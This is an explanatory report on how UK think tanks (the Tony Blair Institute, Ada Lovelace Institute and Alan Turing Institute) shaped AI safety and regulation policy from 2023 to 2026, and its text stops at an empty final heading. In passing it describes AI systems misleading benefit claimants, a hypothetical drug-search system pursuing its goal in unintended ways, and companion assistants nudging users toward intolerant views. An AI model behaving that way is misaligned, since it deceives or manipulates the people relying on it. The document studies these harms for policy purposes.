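Blair and Hague wanted the prime minister's office to take much more direct control. It and DSIT would share a team that worked mainly on AI at first. The government had announced the Foundation Model Taskforce in April with £100 million, and Blair and Hague wanted its head to report directly to the prime minister. The Taskforce would look for worthwhile projects during an exploratory period, then ask the prime minister to approve its priorities.

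Blair and Hague also wanted to shield research from the Treasury, which normally asks for a business case setting out what a project will cost and deliver. They objected that nobody can say beforehand what research will discover. That is fair, but their proposal would remove a check on waste just as the budget rose, and they suggested little to replace that check beyond the prime minister's attention.

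Every department in the rest of the civil service would get a chief AI officer. Officials and ministers would rehearse possible futures in war games, because nobody could forecast the technology precisely. For a few very large or irreversible decisions, officials might have to analyse the likely effects of AI, much as they already assess environmental effects.

Blair and Hague also wanted British departments to pool their data so that AI could estimate who was eligible for a payment, pass difficult cases to a person and send the money. They noted that families in Austria start to receive child-related benefits within days of registering a birth, without applying. Under such a system, the disabled man who gave up after the benefits office's chatbot misled him might have been paid without applying. However, if the system had wrongly ruled him out, he might never have known that he had been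 considered. The report recommended a database where people could report failures of AI in the public sector, including unfair treatment, but it focused more on making the service work than on appeals.

Institute staff stressed different parts of the programme to different readers. They presented Sentinel to effective altruists as the report's safety proposal, and told people more interested in economic progress that Britain would not capture the value of AI without thorough reform of Whitehall.

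### What government built

In November 2023 the government turned the Taskforce, by then called the Frontier AI Taskforce, into the AI Safety Institute (AISI), which it renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025. AISI closely resembles Sentinel in some respects.

| | Sentinel, as proposed | The Taskforce and AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Testing the most capable models | Core task | Core task |
| Research | Safety methods, and new kinds of AI that are easier to interpret | Mainly tests and safety methods for existing kinds of AI |
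| Access to companies' models | Voluntary at first, perhaps compulsory later | Voluntary |
| Regulation | "Brain" of a British and an international regulator | No regulatory powers |
| Leadership | Technical expert, such as the head of a leading laboratory | Ian Hogarth, a technology entrepreneur and investor, chaired the Taskforce |
| Money | DeepMind's £1 billion a year as a guide | £100 million for the Taskforce at first |
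| Legal position | Freedoms like ARIA's | Part of DSIT, without a founding law |
| International role | One laboratory that allies could join | One of several national institutes that cooperate |

Ministers adopted the idea that the state should employ its own experts to test frontier models. Hogarth also reported to the prime minister, though he reported to the technology secretary as well. Ministers did not adopt the proposals that would have given Sentinel power over companies: compulsory access, a regulator for it to advise, and tests as a condition of selling to governments. The exascale computer did not arrive within a year either.

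These similarities are weak evidence that the report influenced ministers. The Taskforce was two months old when the report came out, and Blair and Hague praised the government for creating it. Their proposals may have helped turn a unit meant to build British capability into one that tested models for danger, but other people were pressing for the same change.

### Access to both parties

Blair and Hague were unusual allies, since Hague, later foreign secretary, had led the Conservatives against Blair in the 2001 general election. They said they wanted to help "all political parties", which was also good strategy because the Conservatives were then in power and Labour was well ahead in the polls. A Conservative government could adopt a plan with Hague's name on it without seeming to borrow from Labour, and a future Labour government could keep it.

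In July 2023, a month after the report, the Labour leader Keir Starmer joined Blair on stage at the institute's annual conference. At the next year's conference, five days after Labour won the general election, Blair said there was "only one game changer", the technological revolution. In Politico, Clarke (2024) described a "tight knot of Blairite ministers" who were carrying his vision for AI into government. The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, appeared with Blair at London Tech Week in 2025, in a conversation that the institute's *The Reimagined State* promotes. Later that year, Kirsty Innes, who had contributed to the June 2023 report, became a special adviser to Kyle's successor, Liz Kendall.

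Few think tanks have a former prime minister to present their work, and Blair's name brings coverage well beyond the specialist press. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience mostly advised officials in private, whereas Blair could speak directly to both ministers and the public. Ministers are unlikely to have missed his institute's proposals, though this doesn't prove that they changed any particular decision because of him.

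### Larry Ellison's money

The institute's income gives it a reach that its British rivals lack. The Brazilian investigative outlet Agência Pública compared its 2023 turnover of $145.3 million with about £4.3 million each for Policy Exchange and the Institute for Public Policy Research, two of London's best-known think tanks. In the same currency, the Tony Blair Institute's turnover was more than 25 times that of either.

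It is hard to work out how much of this comes from Larry Ellison. InfluenceWatch's *Tony Blair Institute for Global Change* gives the dollar value of his foundation's gifts and pledges since 2021 as at least $338 million. Hughes, in *What does the Tony Blair Institute actually do?*, a hostile article in the socialist Morning Star, reports that income rose by 49% to $121 million in one year, which implies about $81 million the year before. If those years are 2021 and 2022, turnover from 2021 to 2024 comes to roughly $509 million:

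$81m + $121m + $145.3m + $161.3m ≈ $509m

Ellison's $338 million is about two-thirds of that. His actual share of income in those years was probably lower, because some of the money was only pledged and some may have arrived later.

Hughes writes that the institute earned most of its money by advising foreign governments. Beefeater Research's *The Which Blair?* finds that the accounts for 2023 and 2024 record the great majority of income as advisory work. This can be consistent with the figures for Ellison, because a donor can pay for advice that a government receives.

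Critics say that the money has made the institute a promoter of technology suppliers, especially Ellison's company, Oracle. Oracle sells databases and cloud computing, which governments need if they follow the institute's advice. The investigative newsrooms Democracy for Sale and Lighthouse Reports interviewed 29 current and former staff. Some described a culture of "AI boosterism" that they thought amounted to lobbying for Oracle, and several had left because of Ellison's influence. According to Canary Trap's *Inside the Tony Blair Institute*, which reproduces part of the investigation, the institute held joint retreats with Oracle and was willing to engage in "tech sales" with governments abroad. Top pay also rose, from $400,000 for the best-paid director in 2018 to $1.26 million for the top earner in 2023, although Blair takes no salary.

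The institute denies the charge. Benedict Macon-Cooney, its chief policy strategist, said there was "no conflict of interest, and donations are ringfenced". A spokesman told the Taipei Times (2024) that "Mr. Blair is not recommending Oracle to the UK Government" and that Ellison's was not the only large donation, but did not directly say whether it was the largest.

Most of the staff spoke anonymously, and people who left over Ellison's influence are not a typical sample. Still, the 29 interviews are stronger evidence than rumour because they are backed by public documents and freedom of information requests. Ringfencing can stop a donor from choosing a paper's conclusions, but it has less effect on which subjects are studied or what kind of person joins an organisation that has grown rapidly on a technology billionaire's money.

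The 2023 report only partly fits the charge. More public computing, pooled data and advice from "leading global tech companies" would benefit suppliers, but compulsory safety tests and international bans would not, at least for the companies developing frontier models. Blair's enthusiasm for government technology also predates Ellison's gifts. As prime minister, he promoted identity cards and a national computer system for the health service. Ellison's money may mainly have given much more publicity to a view Blair already held.

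### From Sentinel to the AI-enabled state

After 2023 the Tony Blair Institute wrote more about using AI inside government. Its May 2024 paper with the AI company Faculty, *Governing in the Age of AI*, estimated that existing technology could save the British state up to £40 billion a year, because so much official work consists of repetitive tasks. Faculty sells its services to government, so a supplier was openly helping to make the case for buying more AI. Its involvement is easier to verify than anything the anonymous staff described. The institute also published advice on a possible AI bill in 2024.

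The projected savings of £40 billion, 400 times the Taskforce's initial budget, help to explain the change of emphasis. Sentinel would have cost a great deal, and its benefit, if it worked, would have been to prevent disasters. A minister short of money has more reason to listen to a promise of savings, even if the estimate proves much too high. In January 2026 the Tony Blair Institute's *Public Service Reform in the Age of AI* went further and argued that AI would let the state expand its capacity without necessarily employing more people.

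By then the institute was worried about public opinion. It had surveyed more than 3,700 British adults in 2025, and Computing's *AI scepticism threatens UK’s ‘superpower’ ambitions, says Tony Blair Institute* reported that 38% saw AI mainly as an economic risk and 20% as an opportunity. Lack of trust was the greatest barrier to using AI. On this view, safety is useful even to those who worry little about catastrophe, because people are more willing to use a system they trust.

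In September 2026 the Tony Blair Institute published *Leading in the Age of AI*, a paper on building an "AI-enabled state". The institute's *Shaping policy & debate* summarises it as a call for a new model of government in which a stronger centre drives technological change across the state. A companion paper covered assurance, meaning independent checks that an AI system is safe and works as its supplier claims. The institute presented assurance as a way to boost "trust and economic growth".

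The papers came out during a public debate over whether to slow AI down. A former Anthropic researcher had accused developers of "gambling with our lives", and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had backed calls to pace frontier development. Koopman (2026), in *Tony Blair warns leaders to resist growing AI 'techlash'*, reported that the institute wanted a much bigger system of independent testing, but warned governments that "doing less" could do great long-term harm to growth and security. Blair also pressed for AI in the most sensitive parts of the state. Harding (2026), in *AI must be at heart of intelligence operations, says Tony Blair*, quoted his warning that countries must choose between adapting and "profound and compounding disadvantage".

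In the 2023 report, Blair and Hague had already wanted Sentinel to help create a British market in AI assurance through government purchasing. But that market was a by-product of a laboratory that might also help to coordinate a slowdown. In 2026 assurance was the institute's main safety proposal, and the institute stated its purpose in the title of the companion paper as "Confident Adoption of Safe AI".

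The institute still supports safety, and its position is not simply inconsistent, because a government can use today's models widely while developers slow down work on the next ones. But it now treats safety mainly as a way to make adoption possible. Before buying a chatbot, a benefits office could use independent checks to find out how often the system misled disabled claimants. Such checks are less suited to determining whether some systems are too dangerous to build at all, which Sentinel was meant to help do.

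## How the Ada Lovelace Institute argued for regulating harms already occurring

The Ada Lovelace Institute started from people whom AI had already harmed, such as a man who has lost a payment. Independent checks on a chatbot do not help him. In 2023 the institute asked what British law would do for such people and concluded that it would often do very little. It said Britain's claim to lead the world on AI would not be credible until ministers fixed this.

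### Origins and method

According to techUK (2018), the technology companies' trade association, the idea for the institute first came up at its Digital Ethics Summit. In March 2018, the Nuffield Foundation announced funding for the institute. That month, a self-driving car had killed a pedestrian for the first time, and the press was widely reporting allegations about how the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had used Facebook data. Colette Bowe, one of the foundation's trustees, mentioned both cases, which involved systems that companies were already using on the public.

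The Nuffield Foundation still funds the institute, which it calls one of its three "expert centres" in its *2025 Annual report*. The institute says it has also received money from two other philanthropic bodies, Luminate and the Health Foundation. Most of the Nuffield Foundation's other research grants concern education, welfare and justice, which may help explain why the institute keeps returning to schools, benefits and policing. The foundation also appoints the institute's chair. In 2020 it chose the computer scientist Wendy Hall, according to the University of Southampton's *Wendy Hall appointed Chair of the Ada Lovelace Institute* (2020). Hall had co-written the government's 2017 review of how to expand the AI industry, so the institute was already familiar to the officials it criticised.

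The Ada Lovelace Institute calls AI "sociotechnical". Its *Strategy 2025-28* (2025) explains that technologies influence the social settings in which people use them, and that those settings influence the technologies in turn. In practice, the institute's staff combine legal analysis with research on the people affected. They did this with biometrics, the use of faces, fingerprints, voices and similar data to identify or assess people. Matthew Ryder, a senior barrister, led an independent review of the law in England and Wales, and a panel of 50 members of the public discussed what they would accept. Together these made a stronger case for new legislation than either would have alone, because the institute could conclude both that the public did not widely support biometrics without safeguards and that existing law did not effectively provide them.

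The method is good at finding where the law fails and whom it fails, but it can't show how often. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience gave ministers probabilities, and the Tony Blair Institute later offered them projected savings. The Ada Lovelace Institute did not estimate the total harm AI was doing, and it could hardly have done so, since few organisations publish evaluations of the systems they use.

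The institute had tried to influence the white paper before ministers wrote it. *Regulate to innovate* (Farmer and Parker, 2021) called for statutory rules on AI in every sector, a central body to oversee them, and more money for regulators. In 2023 the institute counted the rules and the central functions among the recommendations that the government had adopted. This gave the government too much credit, because the white paper included central functions but its principles had no legal force.

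### Three tests of the white paper

The Ada Lovelace Institute responded to the government's plan on 18 July 2023 with a short briefing and a longer report, both titled *Regulating AI in the UK* (2023). Matt Davies wrote the report with Michael Birtwistle and Octavia Reeve. They accepted the government's five principles as reasonable aims and judged the plan by coverage, capability and urgency.

Coverage means that the principles apply throughout the economy. Ministers had left existing regulators to apply them, but the institute pointed out that "large swathes" of the economy had no regulator or only a partial one, so it was unclear who would apply the principles there. No single body oversees recruitment or the treatment of staff, even in closely regulated industries. Several regulators oversee schools and the police unevenly. Central government departments often have no direct regulator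 when they administer benefits or look for tax fraud, and most shops have none either.

Capability means that regulators and others have the powers, skills and money to do the job. Some regulators had told the government that they might "lack the statutory basis to consider the application of the principles". A regulator might also have to ignore a principle that conflicted with its legal duties. Regulators' powers varied widely. Auditing an AI system requires access to its code and data, but education regulators, for example, could not force anyone to hand over such data. The institute thought that regulating AI would cost about as much as regulating aviation, medicines or nuclear power, each of which costs tens of millions of pounds a year or more.

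The institute wanted the government to act urgently, before bad practices became entrenched. The government expected to need at least a year to set up the first version of its framework. The institute expected foundation models to be well established in everyday products by then. Companies were already building them into search engines, office software and language-learning apps.

Meanwhile, ministers were trying to weaken one of the laws their plan depended on. The UK GDPR, the main data protection law, generally prohibits organisations from using a computer alone to make decisions with "legal or similarly significant" effects on someone, such as refusing a loan. The Data Protection and Digital Information Bill, then before Parliament, would have lifted this ban for many types of decision, provided organisations had safeguards such as a way for people to contest the result. The bill would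 also have relaxed the duty to assess risky uses of data in advance and limited the freedom of the Information Commissioner's Office to issue its own guidance. The institute called this "a serious misstep".

The government aimed to reduce the burden on businesses. It could also have argued that a right to contest a decision is worth more than a ban with several exceptions and little enforcement. But people can contest a decision only if they know that a computer made it and have some idea what went wrong, and the institute's legal research suggested that they would often lack this information.

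### A worker whose shifts a computer sets

The institute asked AWO, a data rights law firm, to examine three hypothetical cases. AWO assumed that the government had carried out its plans and that Parliament had passed the data bill. In one case, an employer uses AI to manage shifts.

A scheduling system might, for example, start giving a warehouse worker short shifts at unpredictable hours, so that she earns less and can no longer plan her childcare.

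Before introducing the system, her employer has to comply with the UK GDPR and the Equality Act, but these laws do not cover all the harm she suffers and would not stop the employer from using the system. The Information Commissioner's Office and the Equality and Human Rights Commission enforce them, and have to cover the whole economy. AWO thought neither regulator was likely to prevent the harm, because both lacked information, powers and money. It added that they "have not always made full use of the powers they have".

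So the worker has to act for herself and will struggle to prove what happened. Employment law entitles her to a pay statement, which shows that she is earning less but not why the system cut her hours.

If she does find out, her options depend on the type of wrong. For a breach of data protection law, she has to bring a slow and expensive civil claim in court. For discrimination, she can go to an employment tribunal, but she has to connect her treatment to a protected characteristic such as sex or disability. A discrimination claim won't help her if the system gives everyone equally bad shifts. Other employment claims depend on her legal status and mainly protect people who have lost their jobs. None of these laws gives her a remedy simply because her working conditions have got worse. AWO described redress in this case as "impractical".

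Its other cases were a lender that analyses biometric data in mortgage applications and a Department for Work and Pensions chatbot, built on a foundation model, that advises benefit applicants.

| AWO's assessment | Shift management | Biometric mortgage check | Benefits chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal duties before use | Limited | Medium | Low |
| Chance that a regulator prevents the harm | Unlikely | Medium | Very unlikely |
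| Person's ability to discover and prove it | Low to medium | Poor | Poor |
| Legal right to redress | Medium | Good | Medium |
| Can the person use that right in practice? | No | Yes | Yes |

The mortgage applicant does best because finance has a strong regulator and a free ombudsman, who settles complaints without a court case. Even so, the applicant would find it very hard to discover that the system had done anything wrong.

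The chatbot case resembles that of the disabled man who gave up his claim. Surprisingly, AWO thought redress was practical in the chatbot case. Claimants can appeal against benefit decisions, complain to the department and then go to the Parliamentary Ombudsman. But the disabled man believed the chatbot and never applied, so he has no decision to appeal against. To complain, he would first have to learn that the advice was wrong, and the law does not require the department to explain the chatbot's answer at the time.

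AWO's legal opinion covers three cases that its client chose, and it cannot show how many warehouse workers or claimants are in this position. But AWO did not find failure everywhere, and its reasons for the differences are specific enough for a minister to check. Computer Weekly's *'Significant gaps' in UK AI regulation, says Ada Lovelace Institute* quoted Alex Lawrence-Archer, a solicitor at the firm, saying that people needed strong regulators and "realistic avenues" for enforcing their rights.

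### What the institute asked for

Many of the institute's 18 recommendations would have given workers and benefits claimants something like the protection mortgage applicants already have. It wanted ministers to reconsider the data bill, review the UK GDPR and the Equality Act, and publish a plain statement of people's rights when they deal with AI. It also proposed piloting an AI ombudsman, who would take up individual complaints and tell government which harms were occurring. Ministers were already planning advice services for companies that wanted to apply the principles, and the institute noted that the public had nothing equivalent.

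The Ada Lovelace Institute wanted regulators to have more money, a common set of powers and a legal duty to take account of the principles. It thought a duty merely to "have regard" to them would be too weak, because a regulator could satisfy it with a sentence in a strategy document. It therefore wanted regulators to report to Parliament on their progress against fixed measures. It also called for clearer rules on liability, since large developers might otherwise use contracts to pass the legal risk to the smaller firms that buy their models. It proposed public funding for trade unions, consumer groups and charities to take part, because many could not afford to.

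Several recommendations gave work to the Taskforce. The institute suggested that the new unit should:

- find out what was preventing regulators from enforcing data protection, equality and copyright law against foundation models, many of which the institute thought might not comply
- start a public national record of harms and failures involving AI
- test models for false or abusive answers and for dangerous information, such as how to make a bomb, and separately test the products built on them, for example in medical diagnosis
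- track how much computing power developers were using, as an early sign of new capabilities
- work out with companies what they should have to report about their models, at first voluntarily or by contract and later by law.

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, which later proposed its own system for reporting AI incidents, would have welcomed some of this. It had sent someone to the institute's roundtables for the report, as had the Tony Blair Institute, Google DeepMind, the Trades Union Congress and the Worker Info Exchange. The organisations heard one another's arguments there, though attending did not mean that they endorsed the report.

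The Ada Lovelace Institute disagreed more clearly with the Tony Blair Institute about what government should build. It supported public investment in AI, but doubted that training a rival to GPT-4 would benefit society enough to justify the cost. It preferred tools companies had little reason to make, such as data analysis systems for local councils.

### Safety in a broad sense

By July 2023 the government had made "AI safety" the subject of both the Taskforce and the planned summit, but the phrase had no agreed meaning. The institute proposed that it should mean protecting people and society from the range of harms that AI causes today, and giving them redress when harm occurs.

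The Ada Lovelace Institute divided AI harms into four kinds. AI can cause accidents, in which the institute included both self-driving car crashes and discrimination by recruitment systems. People can misuse AI, for instance to spread false information. AI can also harm society by eliminating jobs or concentrating economic power. Finally, developers can cause harm while making AI, by treating workers badly, damaging the environment or using personal data improperly.

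Two months later, Davies and Birtwistle (2023), in *Seizing the 'AI moment'*, applied this definition to the summit. They pointed out that nobody had an agreed way to decide which models were at the frontier, and that the frontier kept moving. They thought this made the frontier "a poor target for regulation". They also argued that risk depends heavily on where people use a model, not only on its capabilities. The shift-management system illustrates this, since it could be quite crude and still seriously harm the warehouse worker, while a far more capable model used in a laboratory might harm nobody.

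Davies and Birtwistle warned that a definition based mainly on extreme risks would leave every existing AI system out of international efforts. That was probably too strong, because someone worried about biological weapons would also want to test the models already on sale. Their own definition covered so much, from car crashes to the carbon emissions of data centres, that it gave the head of a small new unit little help in choosing what to do first. They proposed choosing by asking "safety for whom, and from what?" and involving the people most affected in the answer. Officials could use this to find harms they had overlooked, but they would still have to rank them.

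### What sector regulators cannot see

A supporter of the frontier-risk frame would reply that some dangers exist before a model is put to any particular use. Suppose a model that a company is training becomes able to guide a novice through making a pathogen. The company has not yet sold it to a hospital, a bank or a benefits office, so no sector regulator has reason to examine it. Then someone steals the model, or the company lets people download it. By the time a regulator sees a harmful use, it may be too late to prevent a disaster, and an ombudsman would not help.

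In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to the UK AI Safety Summit*, Nicole Wheeler, a researcher at the University of Birmingham who works on biological risks, agreed that AI was already causing widespread harm and that attempts to redress it had fallen short. But she said that harms on the scale the summit was considering "can't be addressed after they have occurred". She thought the summit's focus was appropriate, but had one misgiving about the government's shift from discussing foundation models to discussing frontier models, which left out many existing systems. She also warned that some dangerous tools for designing proteins or DNA could run on a personal computer. Rules that applied only to the largest general-purpose models would not cover them.

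This is a good objection to the white paper, and to anyone who thinks only context matters, but it is less effective against the Ada Lovelace Institute, which had made much the same criticism in July. The institute wrote that many regulators could examine technology only when a company was selling or using it, so they might be unable to reach the developer, who was often best placed to fix the problem. Davies and Birtwistle went further and said that many harms "are best dealt with at the development stage".

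The institute supported a good deal of what the frontier-risk side wanted. It asked for regulators to have powers over developers that they could use before a product reached the market. It suggested that companies notify government when they began a large training run, so that officials would have some warning of new capabilities. It referred readers to the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation that worked mainly on advanced models, for the details. It also asked ministers to set aside parliamentary time for a law on foundation models "as soon as possible".

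But the institute wanted reporting rules to cover all powerful foundation models available in Britain, not only new ones. Companies would have to disclose information about their training data and suppliers, which matters more for discrimination and copyright than for biological weapons. The institute also didn't set a level of danger at which a regulator should halt training or block a release, which is the most important decision for someone worried about catastrophe.

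The institute argued that the solutions to familiar harms and to possible existential risks would come from "the same institutional capabilities". This is true of access to information, incident reports and some testing. A regulator that can demand a developer's test results can check them for bias as well as for dangerous knowledge. It is less true of specialised work. A secure laboratory for testing whether a model can help make a weapon does little for warehouse workers, nor would clearing the employment tribunal backlog do much to prevent a pandemic.

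### Advice to the summit

Davies and Birtwistle wanted civil society groups at the summit, including some from poorer countries, and thought such groups might later have a formal role in making or checking international policy. They said a meeting of officials and company executives might overlook harms such as deepfake pornography, whose victims are mostly women. They accepted voluntary promises from companies as a start, provided governments soon replaced them with legal duties and strong penalties.

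Ministers were saying that they would not "rush to regulate". In comments the Science Media Centre collected for the summit, Birtwistle replied that researchers had been documenting the effects of AI for more than a decade. He thought governments did not need better evidence before acting, even if nobody yet fully understood the newest models. He wanted companies to commit to reducing all harms, "not just those at the frontier".

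Afterwards the institute reported in *After the Summit* (2023) that many people in industry, universities and civil society thought the summit's focus "overly narrow". Others were satisfied, including a guest writer for UKTN, who argued in *The AI Safety Summit was a success* (2023) that people should take industry leaders and experts such as Geoffrey Hinton at their word when they warned of danger. Their warnings deserve investigation, but they don't show that the summit had to leave other harms aside.

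### AI assistants and the law, 2025 and 2026

In its September 2025 strategy, the institute sided with neither the enthusiasts nor the pessimists. It thought people who saw AI as an existential threat let "potential future peril" overshadow current harms, and it was equally doubtful of those who dismissed AI as a clever novelty. It accepted that capabilities might advance at unprecedented speed, over years or decades, with sweeping effects on society.

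In 2023 the Ada Lovelace Institute had mainly wanted ministers to widen their idea of safety. By 2025 it was worried that governments would give up existing protections in return for unproven economic benefits. It planned to study whether investors, buyers and the companies that check AI systems could be given reasons to manage risk. The Tony Blair Institute favoured some of the same checks, but the Ada Lovelace Institute also wanted to identify uses of AI that the public would object to even if the system worked.

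On 1 December 2025 the institute published a study with AWO on what it called Advanced AI Assistants, chatbots that are built on foundation models, adapt to their users and take on roles such as therapist, lawyer or companion. The study found that the law in England and Wales gave "no meaningful protection" against the harms they cause, according to MLex's *UK law inadequate for protection against advanced AI assistants, study finds* (2025).

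*UK Laws Do Not Provide Effective Protection From Chatbot Harms* (Smakman, 2025) describes four scenarios, including one in which a legal centre's AI assistant helps someone on legal aid with a dispute over housing or benefits. The assistant gets the law wrong, and the client loses income. To win compensation, the client may have to prove that the developer failed to take proper care, but nobody has settled what proper care means for a product that sometimes invents legal rules. Data protection law entitles the client to general information about how the system uses personal data, but that information won't explain why the assistant gave that answer. A court might also ask whether the client should have checked the advice, although developers design such assistants to win their users' trust.

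The other scenarios involve a wellbeing assistant that misses signs of worsening mental health, a shopping and investment assistant that makes poor decisions for its user, and a companion that gradually pushes someone towards intolerant political views. Some products face stricter rules, but often only above a threshold. For example, an assistant counts as a medical device only if its maker intends it for a medical purpose, so a company can probably avoid those rules by selling it for "wellbeing".

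Smakman found significant gaps in all four cases, whereas the mortgage applicant of 2023 had reasonable protection. The cases and the technology were different, so the comparison doesn't prove that the law had got worse. The four cases show the institute's interests moving closer to those of the frontier-risk side, because emotional dependence and political influence result partly from how a developer trains and designs an assistant, and can occur without a hospital or benefits office being involved. According to the law firm Wiggin, the institute next planned to work with others on concrete reforms.

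The shortage of capability that the Ada Lovelace Institute had described in 2023 persisted. On 4 February 2026, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights questioned the data protection and equality regulators and Ofcom, the communications regulator (transcript in *Human rights and the regulation of AI*, 2026). Computer Weekly reported that at least 13 British regulators had some responsibility for AI but none was dedicated to it, and that they needed more money and closer cooperation to deal with AI's harm to human rights.

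## The Alan Turing Institute between public accountability and national security

The Alan Turing Institute studied regulators' capacity to deal with AI in 2022, a year before the Ada Lovelace Institute made this capacity one of its main complaints about the white paper. The two institutes also surveyed the public together, and people often describe both as a counterweight to the organisations that worried most about frontier AI. That description roughly fits the Turing's public policy programme, but the Turing also worked with the intelligence agencies, and in August 2023 its security centre published a guide to AI risk with the Centre for Long-Term Resilience.

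### Ethics guidance, regulators and standards

In 2019 the Turing published guidance on AI ethics, followed a year later by guidance on how organisations should explain decisions they make with AI. A dozen government departments put the ethics guidance into practice, according to the *Quinquennial Review of The Alan Turing Institute* (2024), an independent panel's assessment for EPSRC, the research council that pays the institute's core costs. The institute itself supplied that figure in a list of highlights, though the panel also called the institute's guidance for policymakers "a significant achievement".

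A benefits office could have used both documents before putting its chatbot online, but if it had ignored them, the disabled man would have had no new rights under either.

The institute has had some influence abroad too. Since 2020 it has worked with the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation, on a method for assessing the impact of AI systems. Rachovitsa reports in *The UK’s Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* that the Council has adopted the method and that the institute is helping to pilot it.

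The 2022 study examined what shared capacity regulators might build, and relied mainly on interviews with them. Florian Ostmann, the Turing's head of AI governance, later told the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee that regulators in the study had felt strongly that any central body supporting them should be independent of government (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2023). He said that when the institute consulted regulators again about the white paper, they stressed funding and said they found it very hard to share information with one another. If one regulator investigated a company's AI system, another with an interest in the same system might have to start from scratch. Ostmann thought Parliament could fix this fairly easily.

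In 2022 the Turing also became a partner in the AI Standards Hub, which came out of the National AI Strategy, with the British Standards Institution and the National Physical Laboratory. A standard is an agreed specification that a supplier can follow and an independent firm can check. Ostmann hoped that certificates of compliance would take a lot of work off regulators, but regulators first had to be able to tell whether a standard was adequate for their purposes, which the hub aimed to help them do. For example, a regulator worried about disabled claimants would learn little from a certificate that a chatbot was fast and rarely went offline.

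Most of this work helped ministers carry out policies they had already chosen. The study of regulators was more awkward for them, because the white paper depended on regulators who doubted they were ready. Even so, the policy programme was closer to government than the word "counterweight" suggests.

### A guide to risk with the Centre for Long-Term Resilience

The Turing launched its Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS) in 2022 to inform security policy. The institute's security partners include the Ministry of Defence, MI5 and GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. CETaS researchers Ardi Janjeva and Rosamund Powell wrote the August 2023 guide with Jess Whittlestone, head of AI policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, and two researchers working with her organisation, Nikhil Mulani and Shahar Avin. The Turing's Defence and Security Programme supported the work.

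The five thought ministers were sending mixed messages. The white paper had put innovation first, while the prime minister now talked regularly about safety. CETaS and its partner blamed a lack of agreement about how to define and sort the risks. They proposed sorting risks by when they arise in a system's life, so nobody had to decide first which ones were existential.

They then set three goals for policy. Government needed visibility into what developers were building and what was going wrong. It needed to promote good practice, and it needed incentives and enforcement because companies would sometimes have commercial reasons to ignore that practice.

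| Stage | Main risks | Visibility | Good practice | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design, training and testing | Loss of privacy, weak security, environmental damage, dangerous capabilities | Developers report on their models; outsiders audit them | Agreed tests and safety thresholds | Register developers, and perhaps later license them |
| Deployment and use | Accidents, malicious use, too much tolerance of error | Collect and share reports of incidents | Checks before release and monitoring afterwards | Legal liability; "red lines" for some uses |
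| Longer-term spread through society | Lost jobs, discrimination, disinformation, international instability, concentrated power | Track job losses and public attitudes | Watermark AI-generated content; train officials | Screen foreign investment; redistribute some of the gains |

The guide illustrates the first stage with a hypothetical medical system that searches for drugs to prevent cancer and finds ones that also kill healthy cells. The system has pursued its goal in a way its designers did not intend, and they need to discover this before anyone uses it.

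An advertiser can tolerate an algorithm that often makes mistakes, because people just ignore advertisements that don't interest them. If a public body uses a similar algorithm to allocate services, someone may go without care. One example cited from the second stage is the Department for Work and Pensions, which was using machine learning to predict which new claims for Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, were fraudulent or incorrect.

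They wanted government to intervene where a risk first arises. Like the Ada Lovelace Institute in July, they thought regulation by sector was necessary but not sufficient.

The guide is good evidence against a simple division into two camps. Researchers who had spent years on extreme risk signed a statement that present harms "remain largely unaddressed". They criticised AI developers for having long forecast future risks and devised technical solutions while neglecting policies that could help now. They wanted people already harmed by AI to be heard at the coming summit. The Turing's researchers accepted that models might develop dangerous capabilities in training, and that government might one day need to license developers. The two organisations also agreed on red lines to keep people in control of the power supply and the nuclear deterrent. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience had wanted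 the nuclear red line since 2021.

But the guide shows less about the Turing's ethicists. CETaS is a security centre, and people who work on national security are used to planning for unlikely disasters, so they were natural partners for an organisation concerned with extreme risk. The line between the Turing's programmes was not sharp, though, since Powell had previously worked on ethics there. The guide also left the hardest question unanswered, stating that its framework did not try to quantify risks or compare them with one another. The head of the new Taskforce could not do everything in the table and so needed an order of priority, which is much harder to agree on than a list.

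### Two witnesses before the Lords

On 17 October 2023, two weeks before the government's AI summit, the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee questioned Ostmann, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute and Katherine Holden of techUK together about large language models and the white paper.

Ostmann broadly welcomed the government's approach and thought its premises still held. Like ministers, he argued that a model's risks depend on how people use it, and that existing regulators might be best placed to deal with the differences between uses. In written evidence the month before, the Alan Turing Institute (2023) had similarly stressed continuity, presenting foundation models as the latest result of growth in processing power and data since the start of the century.

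Birtwistle also saw advantages in regulating AI close to where people use it, but he reminded the peers that his institute had found that British regulators were not equipped to make this work. Ostmann then agreed that the approach was demanding and said he "did not mean to downplay that".

They described the same gap between regulators and developers. Suppose a bank's customer service chatbot relies on a model from another company. The Financial Conduct Authority can hold the bank responsible for what the chatbot tells customers, but it usually has no authority over the developer, and the bank may not be able to find out how the developer trained the model. The competition and data protection regulators do have authority over the developer, but only on competition, consumer or data protection issues. Birtwistle added that even the medicines regulator, which has unusually wide powers, could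 require a developer to prevent discrimination only when its model was part of a medical device.

Their priorities differed more. Ostmann concentrated on information. He wanted regulators to be able to share their findings, and a common reporting framework so that each did not have to approach companies separately. He mentioned a proposal for a central register of models and thought there was a lot to gain from standards and certification. Birtwistle wanted stronger institutions and law. He pressed his institute's existing demands for better-funded regulators that report to Parliament, and for companies' voluntary promises to be followed by legal duties. He also wanted to act sooner, because a technology is much harder to regulate once the economy depends on it.

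Neither Ostmann nor Birtwistle made catastrophe the first priority. Ostmann gave fraud, effects on employment and misinformation as examples of ethical problems. Birtwistle said that regulators in fields such as aviation existed to create trust as well as to manage extreme risk. Asked about new challenges, he talked about models that can take actions for their users and personal assistants that people might become attached to, the subject of his institute's study two years later. But the peers mostly asked about regulators, so the session is weak evidence of what either man thought about catastrophe.

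According to its transcript, the Communications and Digital Committee had opened the same inquiry by hearing Jean Innes, the Turing's chief executive, alongside Ian Hogarth, the chair of the Taskforce. In Parliament, at least, the Turing still had equal standing with the Taskforce.

### Why the Turing had little hold on ministers

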